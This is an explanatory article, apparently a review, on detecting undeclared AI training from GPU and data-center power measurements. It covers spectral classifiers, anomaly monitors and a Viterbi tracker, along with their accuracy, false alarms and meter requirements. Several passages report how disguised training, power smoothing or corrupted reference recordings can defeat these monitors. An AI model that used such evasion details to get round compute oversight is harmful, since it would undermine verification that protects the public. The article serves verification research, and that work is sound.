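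The probe responds poorly to changes slower than 34 Hz, so it can't record a one-second training step directly. The step shows up as a repeating change in the strength of faster fluctuations. Nearly all the signal's power was below 20 kHz, and the phases of the step differed most below 200 Hz. Accuracy was still 95 percent when the researchers cut the sampling rate to about 38,000 readings a second. A facility meter that takes 20 readings a second covers only frequencies below 10 Hz, so its range has almost no overlap with the probe's.

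The inference recordings were repeated forward passes over full batches, much like prefill, with no decoding. The 97 percent therefore doesn't measure how well the method would work on a live serving engine, where requests arrive and finish at different times.

### Counters read once a second

Rahman and Tajdari used nine counters that NVIDIA GPUs already provide, covering processor and memory utilization, memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and data sent to and from the host computer. They read the counters once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200. Their classifier was 98.2 percent accurate on 30-second windows, and it wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the windows of other work as training.

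The program computed 166 features per window. Fifteen were autocorrelations, which compare a signal with a copy of itself shifted by 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 seconds and are high when a pattern repeats at that interval. Another feature tested for a regular period in the power spectrum. To distinguish training from inference, the classifier used the shape and repetition of the signals and ignored absolute levels of power, memory use and clock speed, which helped it work on GPU types that were not in its training data.

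Sensor levels alone would have been a poor way to identify training. In a separate test on an H100, 35 percent of 286 non-training configurations had a ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic within the range seen in training.

Sampling once a second correctly captures only cycles longer than two seconds, and small models on one GPU often have shorter steps. Much of the accuracy probably comes from slower patterns and counters other than power. The operator's software also reads these counters, so a verifier could trust them only if the hardware protected the readings. An external probe avoids that problem but requires physical access to each monitored GPU.

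### Comparing a GPU with its declared work

Both of those classifiers learned from examples of training workloads. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead fitted a model only to recordings of the work an operator had declared, which was prefill, decode and idle time on one H200. The model flags any five-second window that looks unlike these recordings, and an alarm starts when it flags three of five consecutive windows.

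Kimpson tested the monitor on 188 episodes of training hidden within declared inference, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes. It detected all of them, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. The median excludes 47 episodes that began when an alarm was already on. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but less than half an hour of that was decode, so the data are consistent with a rate as high as about six false alarms per hour during decode.

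An alarm means only that the work is unfamiliar. On undeclared non-AI computation, the monitor was in alarm 99.8 percent of the time.

The method depends on two sets of reference recordings. The model learns what declared work looks like from the first, and the second sets the alarm threshold. When Kimpson left idle time and prefill out of both sets, the monitor was in alarm almost constantly during idle time, so a verifier would have noticed the mistake. When idle time was missing from the first set but present in the second, the threshold rose until idle time no longer caused alarms. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes of hidden training and raised no alarms on declared work, so nothing in its normal output revealed the failure. Reference recordings that contained training caused the same kind of silent failure.

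A verifier can check for this problem by running known training. The working monitor flagged all of it, and the one with the raised threshold flagged 0.17 percent. But this test did not expose every corrupted reference, so Kimpson advises verifiers to witness the reference recordings and spread them over several sessions. With references from a single session, the monitor flagged an average of 29 percent of decode windows from other days.

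Kimpson also tried Gargiulo and Kulp's two published classifiers. One flagged every declared prefill window as training, and the other flagged 2.4 percent of them. High accuracy on one collection of recordings therefore doesn't reliably predict the false alarm rate on another. Kimpson's own recordings all came from one small model with 168 million parameters, so they don't show how well the monitor would work on a service with many models.

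When researchers disguised training, detection fell in some tests, and in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests disguise cost 28 to 69 percent of training throughput.

Total energy use only weakly limits how much hidden computation a GPU could be doing. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates that energy readings from an A100 could leave room for hidden work equal to 1.16 times the GPU's full capacity for declared work. Its measurements demonstrated hidden work of at least 0.41 times that capacity. The bound fell to 0.059 only under the assumption that the verifier could also rerun the declared work, along with several other restrictions. The energy-only bound is loose because the energy per operation varied about 25-fold with the number format and the data.

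### Why a single card does not pause

A GPU that trains a model alone already has all the gradients, so it goes straight from the backward pass to the optimizer update without an all-reduce or a wait for slower machines. Its power can dip during the update, but it doesn't have the communication pause that makes thousands of GPUs fall toward idle together.

Even the largest setup that Rahman and Tajdari tested, eight GPUs in one server, should pause only briefly to exchange gradients. The 7.3-gigabyte exchange from the earlier network example takes 0.15 seconds through a 400-gigabit port. Over links 18 times as fast, like those inside some racks, it would take about 8 milliseconds. The pause becomes long when the exchange has to cross the slower network between servers and wait for the slowest of many machines.

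The optimizer update matters less as a job grows. If the GPU reads four 4-byte numbers per parameter and writes three back, it moves 28 bytes for each one. An H200 can move about 4.8 terabytes per second to and from memory, so updating an 8-billion-parameter model would take about 47 milliseconds. Most of the models in Gargiulo and Kulp's standard tests processed 4,096 tokens per step. At the 400 trillion operations per second used earlier, the forward and backward passes for that many tokens take about half a second, so the update takes up nearly a tenth of the step.

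In the 64-GPU example, each GPU holds only about 2.4 billion parameters, and the update takes 14 milliseconds, or 0.7 percent of a two-second step. The update comes right after the gradient exchange, so on a power meter it would look like a slightly longer communication pause. If the pause lasts 0.4 seconds, the extra 14 milliseconds would strengthen the spectral line at the cadence by at most about 3 percent.

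### What disappears in the sum

A power meter cannot measure most of the features that Rahman and Tajdari used. Memory use, clock speeds and host traffic are separate readings on each GPU, and only about 20 of the 166 features describe power alone. Even a single computer adds its own variation to the meter's reading. When Rahman and Tajdari compared a desktop GPU's power counter with a meter at the wall socket, the wall reading typically differed by 38 watts from the value predicted from the counter, even on undisguised workloads.

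Fast changes in power also disappear from the cluster's total because GPUs in a synchronous job are not perfectly aligned. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026), which describes a cluster of about 83,000 NVIDIA GB200 GPUs, reports that power peaks occur milliseconds apart on different GPUs and racks even in synchronous pretraining. Jensen and colleagues treat the racks' power curves as essentially identical, so they multiply one rack's spectrum by the number of racks to get the cluster's spectrum. That works well for slow swings, but for fast ones a few milliseconds is a large part of a cycle, and one GPU's rise cancels another's fall. If the timing differences have a typical spread of s seconds, the fraction of a swing at frequency f that remains is exp(−2π²f²s²).

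Power supplies also smooth out brief changes in a GPU's load. *AI Load Dynamics* (Li and Li, 2025) recorded a power step of about 180 watts on a desktop GPU. The current drawn from the wall barely changed for 20 to 50 milliseconds, while capacitors in the power supply made up the difference.

The table combines these effects for 100,000 GPUs in one job. It assumes a timing spread of 3 milliseconds and treats each power supply as a simple filter with a response time of 30 milliseconds:

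| Frequency | Left after timing differences | Left after power supplies | Left after both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Hz | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| 10 Hz | 98% | 47% | 46% |
| 50 Hz | 64% | 11% | 7% |
| 200 Hz | 0.08% | 3% | 0.002% |

The combined signal therefore fades between 34 and 200 Hz, the range where Gargiulo and Kulp's probe found the clearest differences between phases. A meter that averages over half a second would remove nearly all of the signal that remains in that range.

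Sensors already in the racks may be too slow to track training steps. In the 100-megawatt cluster, the racks' power supplies report a running average over one second, and the monitoring system logs a value every few seconds. The averaging would hide the power variation within a one-second step, and the slow logging would make longer steps hard to follow. An oscilloscope on the rack's input gave better readings, but the engineers considered it too intrusive to install everywhere.

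The sum also hides what each chip is doing. A five-second episode on one GPU, which Kimpson's monitor can detect, changes a site's load by a few hundred watts out of tens of megawatts. A detector on the site's supply, such as the one by Kimpson and colleagues, has to look instead for the rhythm shared by the chips in a large job.

### How many cards would need a sensor

Monitoring every GPU separately would produce many false alarms. At one false alarm per monitor every 8.8 hours, 100,000 monitors would raise about 11,000 an hour. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier would wrongly flag about 3,000 of 100,000 serving GPUs in each window if its errors were spread evenly.

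A verifier looking for a large run could monitor a random sample instead. If a tenth of a site's GPUs were training, a sample of 50 would have a 99.5 percent chance of including at least one of them, as long as the operator could not choose where to run the training after learning which GPUs had probes. Typically, about five of the 50 monitors would stay in alarm throughout the run. The whole sample would also produce about six false alarms an hour, though in Kimpson's idle recordings false alarms took up less than 0.1 percent of the time. The verifier could therefore ignore short, isolated alarms and investigate groups of alarms that persisted.

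The sample would not reduce the work of building a reference for Kimpson's method. The reference has to include every declared workload, and a large service runs many models with constantly changing batches. Kimpson did not test how the number of recordings, or the effort of making them, grows with the variety of declared workloads.

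## A detector for training at the facility meter

A verifier with one meter on a site's supply doesn't need to monitor individual GPUs, but must rely on the rhythm they share during a large job. The October 2026 paper by Kimpson and colleagues is the most direct test of this approach. They simulated a data center's power with and without a large training run. Their detector found at least 96 percent of the runs in five-minute records, with false alarms in 1 percent of the records that contained no large run. How well it would work at a real site depends on how closely the simulated loads resemble real ones.

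### The simulated training run

The model of training comes from Ko and Zhu, who built it to study whether AI data centers could set off oscillations in regional power grids. Each simulated step has a compute phase and a communication phase. A smaller variant represents fine-tuning, in which a developer adapts a finished language model with a smaller dataset.

| | Large training run | Fine-tuning job |
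|---|---|---|
| Cadence | 0.5 to 1.5 Hz | 0.3 to 0.7 Hz |
| Typical variation in step length | 10% | 10% |
| Share of the step at high power | 55 to 80% | 70 to 90% |
| Average fall in power between phases | 30% | 80% |

Ko and Zhu took their model's training cadence from grid reports that link AI data centers to oscillations near 1 Hz, and its other values mostly from published GPU measurements. They had no facility measurements to test the model against. Its curves resemble public traces in shape, though not always in frequency, and researchers at AWS and Meta told them the behavior matched their own experience.

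The 30 percent fall in power is a cautious assumption, because power falls by about 86 percent in the published H100 trace. The square-wave formula gives a spectral line with an amplitude of 16 percent of peak power for a 30 percent fall, if the share of each iteration spent computing is in the middle of the given range. The amplitude in the earlier H100 example is 32 percent.

Kimpson and colleagues added a slow drift in the cadence, because a hot or faulty chip can change the pace of a run for minutes or hours. The length of each step is

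T = 1 / (f₀ × g × (1 + ξ))

where f₀ is the run's basic cadence, ξ is a random variation drawn afresh for every step, and g is the drift. From one step to the next, g keeps 98 percent of its distance from 1 and receives a small random push. A deviation therefore takes about 34 steps to fade by half. The researchers varied the typical size of the drift from zero to 1.5 Hz.

The main run gets 90 percent of the AI load's peak power. Four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs share the rest, each iterating at its own rate. The comparison case has the same eight jobs but no main run, so its record still contains weak spectral lines.

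### The simulated serving load

In the comparison case, serving takes the place of the main run. Ko and Zhu had left serving out, on the grounds that it is small, intermittent and usually housed elsewhere, so Kimpson and colleagues wrote their own model. As fractions of peak power, it consists of:

- a steady load of 50 percent;
- random noise with a typical size of 40 percent, spread evenly from 0.1 to 4 Hz, for decode;
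- a slow change in the strength of that noise, over about five seconds, for the uneven use of experts in mixture-of-experts models;
- pulses of 15 percent that last a tenth of a second and arrive at random about every 12.5 seconds, for prefill.

The researchers chose these sizes themselves and deliberately made serving noisy. Between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz, where the detector searches, the simulated serving load varies more in total than the training run does. Its variation is spread across the range, while much of the training run's is concentrated in one spectral line.

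### Following a line that moves

A test for a peak at one fixed frequency works poorly if the cadence drifts, because the line's energy ends up spread over many frequencies. Kimpson and colleagues instead adapted a Viterbi tracker, a method that engineers have used to follow moving tones in sonar recordings and that physicists use to search for gravitational waves. The tracker works in four steps:

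1. It cuts the five-minute record into 36 frames of 16 seconds. Each frame starts eight seconds after the one before, so neighboring frames overlap by half.
2. It computes the spectrum of each frame. A 16-second frame separates frequencies 1/16 Hz (0.0625 Hz) apart, which gives 23 frequency bins in the search range.
3. It divides the strength of each bin by the median strength in the same frame and takes the natural logarithm. The result is the bin's contrast. A contrast of 2.5 means that the bin is about 12 times as strong as the median, and a rise or fall in the power of the whole site leaves contrast unchanged.
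4. It looks for the path through the frames, with one bin per frame, that collects the most contrast. For each bin that the path moves up or down between frames, it loses one point.

The score of the best path is

V = (1/N) × max [ Σ L(kⱼ, j) − λ Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁| ]

where N is the number of frames, kⱼ is the path's bin in frame j, L is the contrast of that bin, and λ is the penalty of one point per bin. The maximum is over all possible paths.

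A small example with invented contrasts shows how this works. Suppose there are four frames and four bins:

| Frequency | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0000 Hz | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.3 | **2.6** |
| 0.9375 Hz | 0.4 | 0.6 | **2.4** | 0.8 |
| 0.8750 Hz | **2.5** | **2.3** | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| 0.8125 Hz | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.5 | 0.1 |

For each cell, the program keeps only the best total of any path that ends there, so it doesn't have to try every path. In frame 2, the best path to 0.875 Hz has stayed at that frequency and has 2.5 + 2.3 = 4.8 points. In frame 3, it moves up one bin, for a total of 4.8 − 1 + 2.4 = 6.2. In frame 4, it moves up again, for a total of 6.2 − 1 + 2.6 = 7.8. Dividing by the four frames gives a score of 1.95. A path that stayed at 0.875 Hz throughout would score 1.28.

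The real search has about 10^49 possible paths but needs fewer than 20,000 comparisons.

In noise, the strongest bins in consecutive frames are usually far apart, so a path that followed them would lose more in penalties than it gained in contrast. The tracker returns a best path for any record, including noise. In one example, simulated serving scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91.

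The penalty is small for slowdowns typical of real runs. If a slow chip lowered a run's cadence from 0.5 to 0.37 Hz, the line would move by about two bins. The one-time penalty would be two points, or less than 0.06 after averaging over 36 frames.

### Detection rates

Kimpson and colleagues simulated 200 records with a large run and 200 without for each amount of drift. They set the threshold so that at most two of the 200 records without a run raised an alarm:

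| Typical drift in cadence | Tracker | Fixed-frequency test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98% |
| 0.1 Hz | 100% | 59% |
| 0.4 Hz | 100% | 23% |
| 0.8 Hz | 99% | not given |
| 1.5 Hz | 96% | not given |

The fixed-frequency test searches for the tallest peak in a spectrum made from segments of about 51 seconds. A stricter test requires the steps to stay in phase for the full five minutes. Even without drift, it detected at most 3 percent of runs because of the 10 percent variation in step length.

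The tracker's advantage in practice depends on how much the cadence of real runs drifts. Meta reported that throughput changed by only 1 to 2 percent over a day in its Llama 3 run, which is too little to affect either method within five minutes. The fixed test missed 41 percent of runs when the cadence drifted by 0.1 Hz within about a minute, but that is a much larger drift. No public record shows the cadence of a large run step by step, so it is unclear which row of the table is closest to ordinary practice. The tracker performs almost as well as the fixed test when there is no drift, so a verifier has little reason to prefer the simpler test.

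The false-alarm rate is less certain than the detection rate. Two alarms in 200 records are consistent with a true rate of about 0.3 to 3.6 percent.

### From five minutes to a day

A day contains 288 five-minute records, so a false-alarm rate of 1 percent would produce about three false alarms a day at a site that only serves models. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the records into one running decision. They compared each new score with 5,000 scores from simulated records without a large training run. Each record gets a weight of 1/(2√p), where p is roughly the share of simulated scores at least as high as the new one. The detector multiplies the weights of successive records and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000.

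Without a training run, the weights average 1, so the product has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching the limit, however long the verifier watches. A score in the top 1 percent has a weight of 5, so five such records in a row are enough to raise an alarm after 25 minutes. A score higher than all 5,000 comparisons has a weight of about 35, so two such records are enough. In 2,000 simulated days without a large run, the method raised three false alarms, close to the intended rate.

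These simulated days began with training already under way. Most records from a serving site have weights below 1, so the product shrinks when no training is running. After one quiet day it would typically be around 10^−24. A training run that started then would need roughly one and a half to three hours to trigger the alarm at the two weights above. Resetting the product each day would shorten the delay, but each day would then have its own 0.1 percent risk of a false alarm.

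The 0.1 percent guarantee also requires that false alarms in different records be independent. A cooling system or a small permitted job with a steady rhythm could raise the score for weeks, and the product would grow even though no large run was present.

The researchers also tested disguised training. The most effective disguise evaded this day-long test in only 13 percent of runs, and a small model trained with it needed 93 percent more compute to reach the same quality.

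### The meter a verifier needs

The standard simulation used a meter that takes 20 instantaneous readings a second. Kimpson and colleagues then made the meter worse and measured how many ordinary runs the tracker still found:

| Meter | Runs detected |
|---|---|
| 2 to 20 readings a second, no averaging | nearly all |
| 1 reading a second, no averaging | 33% |
| 1 reading every two seconds, no averaging | no better than chance |
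| 20 readings a second, each averaged over half a second | 94% |
| 20 readings a second, each averaged over one second | 32% |

A verifier therefore needs at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. The rack sensors in the 100-megawatt cluster don't meet this requirement, however often the operator reads them, because they report one-second averages.

The averaging limit comes from the range of possible cadences. The formula for a meter's averaging window gives the share of the swing that survives:

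| Cadence | Quarter-second average | Half-second average | One-second average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 Hz | 97% | 90% | 64% |
| 1.0 Hz | 90% | 64% | 0% |
| 1.5 Hz | 78% | 30% | 21% |

Averaging weakens a line and its neighboring frequencies, so a weaker line is not always harder to find. But averaging weakens high frequencies more than the middle of the search range, which sets the median, so lines at high frequencies lose contrast. With a half-second window, a line at 1.5 Hz loses about 1.5 points of contrast relative to a line at 1 Hz.

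At two readings a second, the meter cannot correctly record cadences above 1 Hz. The tracker still detects them because of aliasing. For example, a line at 1.3 Hz appears at 0.7 Hz, which is inside the search range. A meter that filters out fast changes before sampling would lose these lines, and would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the full range.

Without the filter, the detector can mistake other oscillations for training, which the simulation doesn't account for. Cheerla describes the data center power supplies that oscillated at about 14.7 Hz for two hours. A meter that takes two instantaneous readings a second would record this as a 0.7 Hz line, which looks like training. If each reading averaged the power over half a second, only about 4 percent of the false line would remain. A meter that samples well above the frequencies of such faults would avoid the problem.

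### Suppressed swings and where to put the meter

Electrical equipment between the chips and the meter may weaken some frequencies more than others. Kimpson and colleagues simulated this by suppressing a band of frequencies about 0.7 Hz wide. Removing half of the swing at the band's center hardly changed detection. When they removed 90 to 100 percent and centered the band at 1.0 to 1.2 Hz, the tracker still detected 45 to 63 percent of runs, because some cadences lay outside the band. The same band centered at 0.6 Hz lowered detection by at most 2 percentage points.

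Power smoothing for the grid acts on the whole search range. As long as it reduces the line and the variation around it together, contrast stays about the same, and detection fails only when the line falls to the level of the meter's own noise. The simulated meter has a typical error of 4 watts on an average reading of several hundred, so the simulated line would reach that level after being reduced by a factor of roughly 200. For a cadence of 0.5 Hz, a 90 percent power floor on the GPUs reduces the line by a factor of about 9, and the rack battery reduces it by a factor of about 31, so either alone would leave it easy to find. Using both, as Choukse and colleagues recommend, reduces it by a factor of about 270, which could hide an honest operator's run from this meter. In a real building, cooling and other equipment add noise, so a smaller reduction would hide the line.

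A verifier can respond by moving the meter to the chips' side of the storage, where the load still swings. Kimpson and colleagues point out that a meter on the storage would also work. A battery that flattens the load has to charge during every communication phase and discharge during every compute phase. In the earlier 100-megawatt example, the power flowing into the battery reaches about 61 megawatts in every communication phase, so a meter on the battery's cable would show the rhythm that is missing from the grid supply.

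This is simple when one large battery serves the whole site. With storage in the racks, the meter has to go inside the rack, and 100,000 GPUs fill about 1,390 racks of 72. The verifier wouldn't need to monitor every rack, because all the racks in a synchronous job have the same cadence. But to learn how many racks are in the job, the verifier would have to compare several and check whether their power falls at the same moments.

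A rack meter also lacks the main advantage of a facility meter, which is that variations in the load of different replicas of a served model cancel out. A rack may hold only one replica.

A meter too far from the data center can pick up oscillations from other loads. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* notes that NERC's May alert lists electric arc furnaces, which melt scrap steel, alongside AI training as the loads most likely to force oscillations on the grid. A verifier using a utility's sensor on a shared line would have to rule out such loads nearby, so it is better to meter the data center's own supply.

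### Other loads that trigger the detector

The tracker finds a lasting rhythm, whatever causes it. To see how much this matters, Kimpson and colleagues gave the verifier more than the tracker's score. They trained three classifiers that used several features of each record or the shape of its power curve, and all three separated simulated training from simulated serving perfectly. They then tested the classifiers on five loads that train no model:

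- a serving system whose requests arrive in regular waves at 0.9 Hz;
- a non-AI program that repeats a cycle of heavy and light computing;
- a power controller that switches up and down at 0.4 Hz;
- a job that computes gradients but never updates a model;
- a job that performs complete training steps and throws away each update.

Every classifier labeled all five as training in at least 97 percent of records. Even a better classifier could not solve the problem completely, because in the last case the chips do the same work in the same order as in real training. The power curve is therefore identical, and only the use of the result differs.

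The same three classifiers were less consistent on a training run without strict synchronization, whose cadence drifted and slipped. One detected all of the run's records, another 59 percent and the third 47 percent. All three detected a run that made up half of the site's load.

On a single A100, the researchers measured a rhythm between 0.31 and 0.45 Hz that came from the card's own power controller and appeared whenever the load varied. It should matter little at a large site, because the controllers of separate cards act independently. If each card's power moved 30 watts from trough to peak, as in one of their simulations, 100,000 cards would produce a combined swing of about 9.5 kilowatts, compared with a line of 24.9 megawatts from a synchronous job on 100,000 H100s.

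Periodic serving is the greater concern, since a large group of GPUs can follow the same cycle in step. Kimpson and colleagues name busy prefill pools and offline batch work as likely cases. The prefill groups in DeepSeek's system and its open reproduction cycled at 0.48 and 0.38 Hz, both within the search range. Batch turnover, the slow rhythm of equal-length requests, can also fall in that range. Of the 22 turnover periods that Wang and colleagues list for different GPUs and models under constant load, four are between 2.5 and 3.3 seconds, or about 0.3 to 0.4 Hz. At a large site, the power swings of separate prefill groups would mostly cancel, but a meter on one rack would record a single group's swings at full strength.

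Gravitational-wave researchers keep catalogs of the false lines that their instruments produce. Kimpson and colleagues suggest a similar list for each monitored site, though compiling it would require access to the site's hardware. If the rules allow small training runs, the list would also need to include the spectral lines those runs produce. Kimpson and colleagues found in a companion paper that total energy use only weakly limits how much computation a site could hide, so it would not reliably show how large a run is.

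### Testing the serving model against measurements

Every record in these tests is synthetic, and the serving simulation is less well supported than the training simulation. Its noise represents decode, but real decode iterations repeat at roughly 10 to 50 Hz, well above the simulation's 4 Hz limit. Real variation between 0.1 and 4 Hz would more plausibly come from requests arriving and finishing.

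No published measurement confirms the simulated band. The traces from Wilkins and colleagues stop at 2 Hz. Li and colleagues read their sensor every 50 milliseconds, but its value changed only about every half-second and may be an average over as much as a second. Wang and colleagues' sensor also smooths its readings over about a second. The range above 1 Hz, where much of the simulated noise lies, is almost unmeasured.

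The simulated noise is closer in size to that of one server than to that of a whole site. Including the constant overhead, the simulated serving load typically varies by about 54 percent of its average. Wilkins and colleagues found 58 percent for one server and 13 percent for their simulated site. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that they model a single instance and that the combined load of independent replicas would vary less.

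This makes their test harder than a real site in one respect, but it is easier in another because the large run replaces serving completely, whereas the two may run side by side at a real site. In that case, the number of serving replicas matters. By a rough calculation, training would need about 40 percent of the site's peak power for its spectral line to match the serving noise in one frequency bin if all serving fluctuated as one instance, but only about 2 percent if there were 1,000 independent replicas.

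Assuming that the noise is spread evenly across frequencies favors the detector. Wilkins and colleagues found that GPU power jumps when a request starts or finishes and stays fairly level in between. The variation from such random steps falls roughly with the square of the frequency, so the lowest bin in the search range would be about ten times as strong as the middle one. Because the tracker divides every bin by the same median, it would find a path along the bottom of the range with a score of about 2 in nearly every record. The threshold is 0.91, so a compliant site would set off constant alarms. Adding replicas would not help, because it changes the size of the noise but not how it falls with frequency.

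Steady serving also looks less like even noise in the measurements by Wang and colleagues. On their scale, 0 means that all the variation is at one frequency and 1 means that it is spread evenly across frequencies. Serving averaged 0.79 on A100s, 0.53 on H100s and 0.41 on H200s. The constant test load and the slow sensor both lower these values, so real traffic is probably more irregular.

A verifier could correct for the slope by comparing each frequency with its own usual level at that site. Kimpson and colleagues likewise recommend setting the threshold from a facility's own records, provided those records contain no training. Someone has to check this, because their single-GPU tests showed that training in the reference recordings can keep a monitor from detecting training, without any warning.

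### Cadences outside the search range

The assumed range of 0.5 to 1.5 Hz for large runs may be too narrow. Cheerla cites a year of Dominion data in which one data center's load cycled near 0.40 Hz, possibly because of training. That is below the assumed range but within the tracker's search range of 0.3 to 1.7 Hz. The training rack that Jensen and colleagues measured had its deepest dips every 22 seconds, which puts its main line far below the search range. Searching that low would require longer frames, because a 16-second frame is shorter than one cycle.

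Kimpson and colleagues plan to measure real training on many GPUs with an external meter but don't yet have the hardware. Cheerla concludes in a review that outsiders can't confirm the signatures of real facilities without private data. Utilities already have some of those data. Dominion's sensors can report 30 times a second, which meets the sampling requirements. A few days of their records from a site known to be serving users would show whether its power has the even noise, without spectral lines, that the detector's false-alarm rate depends on.
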